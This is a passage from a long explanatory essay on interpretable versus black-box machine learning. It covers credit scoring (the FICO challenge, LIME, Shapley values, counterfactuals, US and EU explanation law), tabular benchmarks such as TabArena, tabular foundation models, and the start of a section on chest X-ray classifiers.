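The Broward County results fit the claim about accuracy but are weak evidence for it. All the models were right about two thirds of the time, and different models often tie when an outcome depends heavily on chance or on facts nobody recorded. Such a tie cannot show that a readable model would match a black box's accuracy on a problem where the data contain more predictive information. Rudin also describes her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find and fix faults in the data, which improved predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

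She offers a general reason to expect such ties. If many different models predict almost equally well, forming a large Rashomon set, at least one of them is probably simple. She presents this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists for any particular problem.

Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and a user may not know which. This is a serious objection to a surrogate meant to describe a whole model. It is weaker against a narrower explanation, such as the exact change in one patient's predicted risk when a single input changes. Hatherley and colleagues' reply that approximate explanations can still be useful also applies here. Publishing the COMPAS formula would make a surrogate unnecessary, so the case supports openness more directly than it supports replacing complex models.

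Rudin makes a more practical point about high-stakes decisions, where a judge often has to combine a score with facts it leaves out. COMPAS risk scores do not account for the seriousness of the current charge, for example, but a judge who cannot see the formula may assume they do.

One objection is that most of Rudin's evidence comes from tabular data. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images, but argues that interpretable networks can be built to classify an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples. She also concedes that interpretable models can take more effort to build. They require subject experts, finding the best model can be computationally hard, and many organisations have no one trained to do it. She answers that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. That is convincing for a court system that will apply one model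 to thousands of people, but less so for a small hospital with no statistician.

Companies also have little reason to develop a model that fits on an index card, since nobody would pay to license it. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem. That rule would work only if someone checked the comparison, because a seller could easily make its product look better by fitting a poor regression, as medical researchers have often done by accident.

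## Credit scoring: giving reasons for one decision

American law requires lenders to state their main reasons for refusing someone credit. A lender can use a model that yields the reasons directly, or a black box with a separate method for explaining each refusal. Entrants in a public contest in 2018 could use either approach on the same loan records.

### The FICO challenge

The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), whose credit score is the most widely used in the United States, organised the contest and released records of homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. According to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), the data cover 10,459 applicants who wanted between $5,000 and $150,000, with 23 variables from credit bureau files. Contestants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments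 within two years, and to explain both the whole model and individual predictions. FICO also wanted the predicted risk to only rise or only fall as certain variables increased, so that a longer credit history, for example, could never count against an applicant.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the entry of a team based mainly at Duke University, which included Cynthia Rudin. The team built a readable model, expecting it to predict about as well as a black box, in line with Rudin's general argument about tabular data. They admitted that their entry might suit borrowers better than it suited FICO, which could have commercial reasons to keep a formula secret.

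Their model works like a traditional scorecard with two layers:

1. Divide each variable into ranges and give each range a number of points.
2. Sort the 23 variables into ten groups, called subscales, such as one for late payments and one for the length of the credit history. Add up the points in each subscale and convert the total into a risk of default with the logistic function.
3. Multiply each subscale's risk by a weight, add up the results and apply the logistic function again.

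One subscale has a single variable, the "external risk estimate":

| External risk estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| 63 or less | +1.80 |
| 64 to 70 | +1.02 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.27 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.33 |
| 81 or more | −1.09 |
| No credit bureau record | +1.09 |

The training procedure allows only downward steps from one range to the next, so a better estimate can never add points. An applicant with an estimate of 61 gets 1.80 points, which the subscale converts into a risk of 81.9%. But although this model is readable, one of its inputs, the external risk estimate, is a score that an unreadable model computes from other risk markers. An applicant who learns that a low estimate counted against her still can't see what lowered it.

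### Accuracy on the home-equity data

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the model with many others in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, using ten splits of the data into training and test cases. They ran most methods twice, once on the original variables and once on the yes-or-no inputs they had prepared for their own model, such as "estimate below 64".

| Model | Accuracy, original variables | Accuracy, yes-or-no inputs | AUC, yes-or-no inputs |
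|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| One-layer additive model | – | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Best neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Single decision tree | 70.2% | 71.2% | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The differences among the first five models in the right-hand columns are too small to distinguish from chance. Preparing the variables mattered more than choosing the model, since it raised logistic regression's performance by 3.2 percentage points.

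XGBoost gained 2.3 points from ready-made thresholds, which is surprising because it finds its own. Coarser inputs may have kept it from fitting noise. Or the team may have used the outcomes of test cases as well as training cases to choose the thresholds, which would inflate every figure in those columns. The random forest also did worse than a single tree, which suggests poor settings, since Breiman found the reverse on all ten of his data sets. The comparison is therefore better evidence that additive models match boosted trees here than that they beat random forests.

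IBM won first place with an even simpler model. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes it as two rules with three conditions each and reports an accuracy of 72%, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. The judges showed data scientists an entry's explanations without its predictions, asked them to work out what the model had predicted, and considered how long they needed. Two short rules have an obvious advantage in such a test, which measures how easily people can simulate a model, not whether a refused applicant learns anything useful. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) adds that an accurate but uninterpretable algorithm might have done well at this task too.

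The IBM and Duke entries are evidence that this problem did not need a complex algorithm. They are weaker evidence that complex machine learning algorithms can be explainable, which FICO said the winners proved when it announced them.

### LIME: a straight line near one case

A lender that keeps a black box needs a way to explain individual predictions. The next examples use an invented applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000. The black box estimates her risk of default at 60%, and the lender refuses anyone above 50%.

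Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (*local interpretable model-agnostic explanations*) in 2016. It builds a surrogate model that only has to imitate the black box near one case:

1. Create many artificial applicants by randomly changing the real applicant's values.
2. Run the black box on each of them.
3. Give each artificial applicant a weight that shrinks with distance from the real one.
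4. Fit a small linear model to the black box's outputs, using these weights, and report its few coefficients as the explanation.

Suppose that at her income the black box predicts a 60% risk for debts of $18,000 or more and a 45% risk for smaller debts. To keep the example short, only the debts vary. LIME draws debts of $15,000, $20,000 and $25,000, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the black box predicts risks of 45%, 60% and 60%. The best-fitting line rises by 1.5 percentage points per $1,000, so LIME's explanation is that her debts raised her risk.

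A second run might draw $19,000, $20,000 and $21,000. All three get 60%, so the line is flat and debts seem to have no effect. Real applications use thousands of draws, which makes the result steadier. But the user must still choose how quickly the weights shrink with distance, and a narrow setting gives the flat line no matter how many draws there are. Neither line shows the applicant the step at $18,000, which is what she needs to know.

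### Shapley values: dividing up a prediction

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the variables are the team, and the method divides the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the average risk. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when only the variables in the set S are known. With n variables, the share of variable i is

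φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The second bracket is the change in predicted risk when i becomes known. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i.

Suppose the predicted risk is 0.20 with neither variable known, 0.30 with only income known, 0.40 with only debts known and 0.60 with both. There are two orders:

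| Order | Added by income | Added by debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Debts first | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.15** | **0.25** |

The two shares add up to 0.40, exactly the difference between her risk of 0.60 and the average of 0.20. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to add up to that difference.

The number of sets doubles with each additional variable, so FICO's 23 variables require computing v(S) for about 8.4 million sets. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, computes exact values for random forests and boosted trees much faster by following all the sets down each tree together. Its running time depends on the number and size of the trees instead of doubling with every variable. Neural networks lack this tree structure, so analysts usually estimate their Shapley values from a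 sample of sets.

A faster calculation still requires a choice about what "not known" means. One option is to fill in the missing variable with values from randomly chosen applicants, but this can create combinations of values that no real person could have, a fault it shares with permutation importance. The other option is to draw values only from applicants who resemble this one on the known variables, but then a variable that the model never uses can receive a share. If a model uses debts but not income, and people with low incomes usually have large debts, learning her income still changes the expected prediction, so a lender could give "income" as a reason even though its model ignored it.

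### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an applicant's data that reverses the decision. Formally, it is the case x′ closest to the real case x that the model puts on the other side of the threshold. The lender accepts applicants with a risk of 50% or less, and the invented applicant's risk drops to 45% once her debts are below $18,000. The explanation is that the lender would have accepted her if she had owed slightly over $2,000 less.

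Unlike a LIME coefficient, this statement is easy to verify by running the model on the changed data. But it does not show how much her income mattered, and there may be several ways to reverse a refusal. An income of $36,000 might also have been enough. Whether $2,000 less debt is a "smaller" change than $6,000 more income depends on how the analyst scales the two variables. The search must also exclude changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger. The lender may have retrained its model by the time she returns with smaller debts.

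*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* deals with the choice among changes by producing several different ones for the same person. The only problem with one applicant's file in the FICO data was a missing external risk estimate, because the credit bureau had no record. She could reasonably contest a refusal on that ground. The Duke model similarly gives an applicant with no record a slightly larger points penalty than one with an estimate of 64 to 70, but anyone can see this in its scoring table without a search.

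### Methods that disagree

For the invented applicant, LIME rated debts as important in one run but not in another, while the Shapley values ranked debts above income. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists who use these methods, and 84% said they ran into disagreements between them in their daily work. When methods name different variables, users have little evidence about which method to trust.

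Even a single method can give different answers, depending on the baseline, meaning the group of people with whom it compares the applicant. The Shapley calculation above used all applicants. Someone who has just been refused may care more about the comparison with people who only just qualified. Suppose those people have debts almost as large as hers but higher incomes:

| Known variables | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just qualified |
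|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Income only | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Debts only | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Share of income** | **0.15** | **0.10** |
| **Share of debts** | **0.25** | **0.02** |

Debts are the main reason in the first comparison and hardly matter in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same.

Defenders of post hoc explanations can reply that much of this disagreement is not real, because the explanations are answers to different questions and can all be correct. LIME estimates how the prediction changes with small changes in the data, Shapley values account for the prediction's difference from a baseline, and a counterfactual identifies a change that would reverse the decision. The reply is good if the lender chooses its question in advance and keeps to it. But it does not justify contradictions between two runs of the same method, and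 it leaves a lender free to pick the most convenient answer. A lender can also produce misleading explanations to hide its real reasons.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model instead. Training penalizes the model when explanation methods disagree about its predictions, and the developer decides how much weight to give agreement. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful to the model. The proposal also lacks the main attraction of post hoc methods, which is that they leave the black box unchanged.

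### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better software cannot remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as Shapley values. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and linear if the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares. The paper proves that for any set of shares, and almost any way a model could behave near the applicant's data, some model has those shares and behaves that way. The shares therefore cannot show with certainty what happens if her data change slightly.

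A model with one variable shows why. Suppose it uses only debts, predicts a risk of 0.60 for the applicant and averages 0.20 over everyone. A complete method must give debts a share of 0.40, the difference between the two. In one such model, her risk falls when she pays off part of her debts. In another, the curve has a dip just above her current debts and a peak just below them, so paying off $1,000 raises her risk. Both models can have the same average and the same prediction for her, so debts get the same share. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that using only the shares to distinguish such models can be no better than guessing.

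This result depends on the model being flexible enough to bend in either direction. If FICO's rule about one-way effects covers debts, it forbids the second model. The theorem also applies only to the shares, and a lender can find out more by running its model with lower debts, as a counterfactual search does.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when one group of variables is correlated, shares for single variables cannot describe even some very simple functions. More usefully, it shows that shares for whole groups of variables can. The Duke model already uses group shares, because its first-level reasons are subscales such as "late payments", each covering closely related variables.

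*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when variables are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete. A complete ranking places every variable above or below every other. For example, the number of late payments and the time since the last one may carry nearly the same information. One model may rely more on the first, while another, trained on a slightly different sample, relies more on the second. If the lender retrains and gets the second model, the ranking must either change, be wrong about one of the models, or leave the two variables tied.

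The size of the problem depends on the type of model. For boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the shares of credit given to two variables with correlation ρ. This is about 5 when ρ is 0.9, although experiments required a correction to the formula. In a random forest, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. The imbalance is worst for the lasso, a form of regression that drops redundant variables, because one variable gets all the credit. The lasso is interpretable, so choosing an interpretable model does not make its reasons stable, but it does make it easy to read off the correct reasons for the model the lender used.

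### Reasons for refusal under American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule's text, under which failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

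The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored, without leaving out a principal one. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The invented applicant could therefore be told only "debts", with no mention of the $18,000 threshold.

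The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. One picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people whose total score was at or just above the passing minimum. The other uses the average for all applicants. If a scorecard simply adds up points, these differences are exactly its Shapley values for two different baselines. American regulators had thus accepted a form of this explanation for simple scorecards, and had accepted that the two baselines can produce different lists of reasons.

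The Duke team's method does not clearly match either of these. It picks the subscales that contribute most to the score, then the largest items within them, without comparing the applicant with anyone. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the four reasons included an average account age of "48 months or less" and another of "69 months or less". The second follows from the first, so the applicant would learn only three separate facts. Even a completely interpretable model needs a sensible procedure for choosing which reasons to give.

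Federal guidance on applying the rule to black boxes has changed. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders using artificial intelligence that they could not just tick reasons on its sample form if those were not the real reasons. A 2022 circular had covered complex algorithms more generally. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

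The duty to give reasons for refusal remains in force in December 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns that duty. The most important one for scoring models removes liability under Regulation B for practices that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent. Two organisations challenged the changes in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). If the changes survive, applicants may find it harder to use an accurate list of reasons as evidence of discrimination.

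Colorado is adding its own requirements from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. This would let people catch an error like the wrong answer on Glenn Rodríguez's COMPAS form, though a list of data does not show how much each item mattered. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds that the state has adopted rules that extend the law's definition of lending services to existing loans and debts and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

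### The European right to an explanation

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. According to the Viennese court that later heard the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

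That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which values stayed the same. The expert thought the company should also supply scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision worked and why it produced its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, however complex its system is. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK, the person scored, how far different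 personal data would have changed the result.

This suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can produce for any black box. The judgment therefore does not oblige lenders to use interpretable models, and publishing one may not be enough if its formula is too complex for the applicant to understand. But the words "actually applied" do require the explanation to be faithful to the model used. A counterfactual tested on that model seems safer on this point than a LIME explanation, which describes a substitute model.

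A company can no longer withhold information from a credit applicant simply by claiming a trade secret. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the company must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian provision that normally excluded access in such cases is incompatible with the GDPR. The ruling binds courts throughout the EU. Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling's consequences for credit scoring.

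The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for the systems themselves. It classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must document them, test their accuracy and design them so that users can interpret their output and oversee their use. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest.

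## Benchmarks across many tables of data

A single problem such as pneumonia or home-equity lending may happen to suit one kind of model, so benchmarks test many models on many data sets in the same way. Their results for older methods support Rudin's view that readable models lose little accuracy on tabular data, but the newest opaque models are clearly more accurate than readable ones.

### Additive models against common methods

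*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty tabular data sets. The researchers searched widely for good settings for each model and used cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used in turn as the test set. This took 68,500 runs, an average of about 245 for each model on each data set. The search answers Efron's objection about unequal tuning. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This contradicts the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but a black box could still be more accurate on particular data sets.

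Doohan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reviewing published experiments. Their 430 data sets came from 143 peer-reviewed papers that each tried an additive model and a neural network on the same data. Earlier reviews had mostly compared networks with linear regression. Networks tended to do better on larger data sets and those with more variables, although this advantage narrowed over time. Additive models remained competitive, particularly on small data sets.

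The review is less informative about modern networks. The most common network in it was the multilayer perceptron, the plain design used in the earlier example of the woman with an infection. Many papers did not report the size of their network or basic facts about their data. The search ended in November 2024, before most of the tabular foundation models that now lead the field were released.

When a paper reported several versions of a model, the reviewers used the best one, which helps whichever type of model had more versions. Analysts also often leave combinations of variables out of additive models because complicated ones are hard to estimate, so some of the additive models in the review were probably weaker than they could have been.

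### The TabArena leaderboard

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built TabArena, a public benchmark to which developers can keep submitting new models. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Of these, 38 are classification problems and 13 are regression problems, which require predicting a number. They removed duplicates, artificial data and very small tables. They also removed images converted into tables, such as handwritten digits, because specialised image models now do such tasks better. This last exclusion probably makes black boxes look less impressive, since Breiman's largest gain for random forests came from recognising printed letters.

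For most models, the researchers tried the standard settings and 200 random alternatives. Unlike many of the clinical researchers, they chose among these using only the training data, and they repeated each test on several splits of the data.

TabArena ranks models by Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A model gains points by predicting better than another model on the same data, and the scale fixes a random forest with standard settings at 1,000. If a model's rating is d points above another's, its expected win rate against that model is

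win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means ten wins for every loss, or 91%.

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full leaderboard as it stood in October 2026. Its classification results include these five models:

| Model | Elo | Expected win rate against the explainable boosting machine | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (tabular foundation model) | 1,929 | 97% | 4% |
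| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 66% | 19% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,302 | – | 22% |
| Random forest | 1,185 | 34% | 25% |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 21% | 32% |

LimiX-2 ran with its standard settings. The entry for each of the other four models is its best result, which came from averaging the predictions of several versions with different settings.

The explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model, thus ranks above the random forest, one of the two original targets of the black-box critique. The 95% confidence intervals of their ratings do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With standard settings the gap is wider, at 1,245 against 1,000. The explainable boosting machine was already ahead in the first leaderboard of 2025. On the 13 regression problems, however, the random forest has a slightly higher rating.

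Two details slightly favour the boosting machine. Erickson and colleagues stopped training other models after an hour but did not enforce this limit for boosting machines, though few runs were long enough for it to matter. The table's entry also averages several versions of the boosting machine, each with its own curves, so it is harder to interpret than a single one.

The other result is that the newest opaque models now lead. In 2025, tabular foundation models did best only on fairly small data sets, but by October 2026 they held the first ten places for classification. The highest overall rating that month was 1,957. *Seldon TFM family* (Angebault, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) describes the official leaderboard of 16 November, where a newer version of LimiX-2 had an overall rating of about 1,998.

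### How large the gap is in AUC

Elo ratings count wins but ignore their size. A model that always wins by 0.001 in AUC gets the same rating as one that always wins by 0.1. The improvability column partly corrects this. For each data set, it compares a model's error with the lowest error of any model:

improvability = (error − lowest error) / error × 100%

For a problem with two outcomes, the error is 1 − AUC. If a model has an AUC of 0.80 and the best model has 0.85, their errors are 0.20 and 0.15, so the improvability is 25%. The leaderboard shows the average improvability over all data sets.

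Improvability can exaggerate small differences between nearly perfect models. In the 2025 results for airline customer satisfaction, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.986 and the best model had 0.995. The improvability is about 64%, although the gap in AUC is only 0.009.

Erickson and colleagues also published AUCs for each data set, which show the size of the gaps directly. These are some examples from 2025:

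| Data set | Logistic regression | Random forest | Explainable boosting machine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Customers leaving a company | 0.816 | 0.913 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.891 | 0.938 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Drivers accepting a coupon | 0.735 | 0.822 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

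On 27 of the 30 problems with two outcomes, the median gap between the boosting machine and the best single model was 0.008, and the largest, on the coupon data, was 0.045. Logistic regression had a median gap of 0.022 and a largest gap of 0.117, so adding curves and pairs of variables recovered most of the accuracy lost by fitting only straight lines. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy lost by using a readable model, because the best model varied between data sets and nobody could have known in advance which it would be. Against LightGBM alone, the boosting machine's median gap was 0.002, although LightGBM should do better in about two comparisons in three.

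The October 2026 leaderboard contains only averages, so it allows only a rough estimate of the newest models' lead in AUC. Over all 51 data sets, the boosting machine's average improvability rose from 14.4% in the 2025 paper to 20.6%, as better competitors appeared. Its median AUC on the 27 problems was 0.81, an error of 0.19. Applying the rise of 6.2 percentage points to that error gives about 0.012, and adding the earlier gap of 0.008 gives a lead of about 0.02. Applying the full 22% improvability for classification problems gives about 0.04, but nearly perfect data sets inflate that average.

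A typical gap is therefore probably between 0.02 and 0.04. The old neural network's lead over logistic regression in predicting pneumonia deaths was about 0.02. Such a gap is much smaller than one might expect from a win rate of 97%, but it is no longer negligible.

### Tests on later periods and new groups

TabArena splits each data set at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. In practice, a bank uses last year's records to predict next year's defaults, and a hospital may use a model developed elsewhere. BeyondArena, a second benchmark from several of the same researchers, includes such situations. Of its 142 data sets, 103 are split at random, and the other 39 are used to test models on later periods or on whole groups absent from training.

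On BeyondArena's 98 classification problems, Cheng and colleagues give the random forest a rating of 962 and the linear model 949. The 13-point gap means the forest should beat the linear model in only 52% of comparisons, compared with 66% on TabArena. The best foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, has a rating of 1,405 and should beat the linear model 93% of the time. Nobody had entered an explainable boosting machine. The ratings themselves are not comparable with TabArena's, because BeyondArena fixes a different model at 1,000.

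Linear models produced more uneven results than forests. Their average rank among the 41 entries was 29.4, close to the forest's 28.9, but their *harmonic mean rank* was better, at 16.6 against 22.0. A model does well on this measure if it ranks near the top on some data sets, even if it ranks near the bottom on others. For example, ranks of 1 and 39 have the same ordinary average as two ranks of 20, but their harmonic mean is about 2 rather than 20. Linear models also had a higher improvability, 31% against 28%, so they tended to lose by more when they lost. Trying both models therefore makes sense, since the linear model will sometimes be both more accurate and easier to read.

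### How a foundation model predicts without training

An ordinary model has to learn each new data set by adjusting its weights or growing its trees. The developers of a tabular foundation model train it once, and it can then predict on a new table without changing any of its weights. For models such as TabAbax and Seldon, the process is as follows:

1. Generate artificial tables. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects and gives each quantity a random formula that depends on its causes. Some quantities become columns, and one becomes the outcome.
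2. Hide the outcomes of some rows in each table, and train the network to predict them from the rows whose outcomes remain visible. TabAbax went through about 32 million tables in the first of its three training stages.
3. Give the finished network a real table of past cases with known outcomes, together with the new cases. It reads them all at once and returns a probability for each new case.

In theory, the ideal prediction averages over every process that could have produced the table, giving more weight to those that fit the known cases better. Suppose only two processes are possible, and both are equally likely at first. Patients with low blood pressure have a 60% risk of death under process A and a 20% risk under process B. The table contains three such patients, two of whom died.

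The probability of these outcomes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 under A and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under B. Process A therefore has a probability of 0.144 / 0.176, or 82%. The predicted risk for the next patient with low blood pressure is 0.82 × 60% + 0.18 × 20%, or about 53%.

Realistic tables involve far too many possible processes for anyone to carry out this calculation. The network learns to approximate the result because predictions closer to the ideal reduce its errors on the artificial tables. It will work well on a real table only if that table resembles some of the artificial ones.

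### A different kind of black box

Once trained, a random forest or an ordinary neural network is a fixed function. It may be too complex to read, but it contains everything the model learned from the hospital's or the bank's records, whereas a foundation model's weights contain nothing about those records. The foundation model's prediction for a patient depends on that patient's data and on every past case in the table, and whatever rule it applies exists only while the calculation runs. Someone who understood all 213 million weights of Seldon, the larger of Neuralk-AI's two open models, would know only how it learns from tables in general.

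This makes mistakes harder to correct. If a hospital gave such a model the Pittsburgh pneumonia records, the model would probably pick up the asthma pattern too. It would have no asthma weight for the hospital to change, and deleting the asthma column could leave the pattern in related variables. Cheng and colleagues warn that mislabelled or unrepresentative rows can make predictions worse without any visible sign.

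Even the layout of the table can affect the result. Seldon's classifier therefore averages eight predictions for each case, made with the columns in different orders and some values transformed.

These models are easier to examine than older black boxes in one respect. An analyst can measure a variable's importance by deleting its column and running the same network again, without the retraining that Hooker and Mentch's method requires. Similarly, deleting a past case can show how much a prediction depends on it. These tests show what information the model relies on, but not how it combines that information.

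### Attempts to explain or replace foundation models

A 2026 study by Biloš and others, cited by Cheng and colleagues, examined the networks' inner workings and found that models with different designs reach similar accuracy and make their final predictions by comparing similarity in fairly simple ways. Many of the later layers contribute little. This suggests an explanation doctors would recognise, which is that a patient's predicted risk is high because similar patients died. However, the network measures similarity using numbers computed from the whole table, so the patients it treats as similar may not be those a doctor would choose.

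Angebault and colleagues instead tested foundation models by their outputs, using artificial data for which they knew the best possible accuracy. In one test, the outcome depended on whether the number of "yes" values among eight yes-or-no variables was odd or even, and 5% of the labels were reversed. Both open Seldon models reached the maximum of 95.4%, but Kumo-Tabular scored only 67.4%, although it ranked near the top of both leaderboards. In another test, the outcome alternated rapidly as a single variable increased. Seldon scored 91.7%, while the older model TabICLv2 scored 50.0%, no better than guessing.

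Such tests can expose a weakness without anyone interpreting the model, but only if someone thinks of the right pattern to test. Neuralk-AI also designed these tests, and its smaller model came first overall.

A third approach is *distillation*, which means training a simpler model to imitate a more accurate one. A lender could ask a foundation model to estimate the risk of default for many applicants and then fit an additive model to those estimates. If the lender used the additive model only to explain the foundation model, it would be a surrogate, with the same weaknesses as ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS. But the lender could also use the additive model to make the decisions. Its curves would then faithfully describe those decisions, though the lender would still need to measure how much accuracy had been lost.

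Distillation may help when few past outcomes are available, because an estimated risk of 30% contains more information than a yes or no. But it cannot remove the limits of the simpler model. An additive model with terms for single variables and pairs could not learn the odd-or-even pattern, because no single variable or pair among the eight gives any information about the outcome on its own.

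## Chest X-rays: heat maps and misleading cues

TabArena excluded images, the kind of data on which black boxes have their clearest advantage. In a table, each column means the same thing for everyone, so a rule such as "more than three prior offences" applies to every defendant. A computer stores an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels as a grid of 102,400 brightness values, and the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next. A rule such as "if pixel 40,211 is brighter than 180, predict pneumonia" could therefore give a different answer if the patient stood two centimetres to the left.

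### How a convolutional network builds its own variables

A *convolutional network* turns pixels into more useful variables before it classifies the image:

1. Slide a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, multiply each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it and add up the results. For example, the two-pixel filter (−1, +1) turns a row with brightness 10, 10, 80, 80 into 0, 70, 0, so it responds only where dark meets bright.
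2. Set negative results to zero. This gives a new grid, called a feature map, for each filter.
3. Apply further filters to the feature maps, shrinking the grids along the way. Later filters can respond to complicated shapes, such as the curve of a rib or a hazy patch.
4. Average each of the final feature maps into a single number, and combine these numbers in a weighted sum, as in logistic regression.

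Training determines all the weights, including those in the filters. DenseNet-121, the network in most of the studies below, has about 7 million weights and reduces a 320 × 320 X-ray to 1,024 feature maps of 10 × 10 squares. Its last step is a logistic regression on 1,024 variables that nobody has defined.

Most of the network's accuracy seems to come from the variables it passes to its final step. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports an average AUC over 14 findings of 0.847 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.840 for a random forest that used the network's 1,024 variables, so the method used for the final step hardly mattered. Using a readable model for that step would not make the whole system readable, because the model's inputs would still have no medical meaning.

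### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

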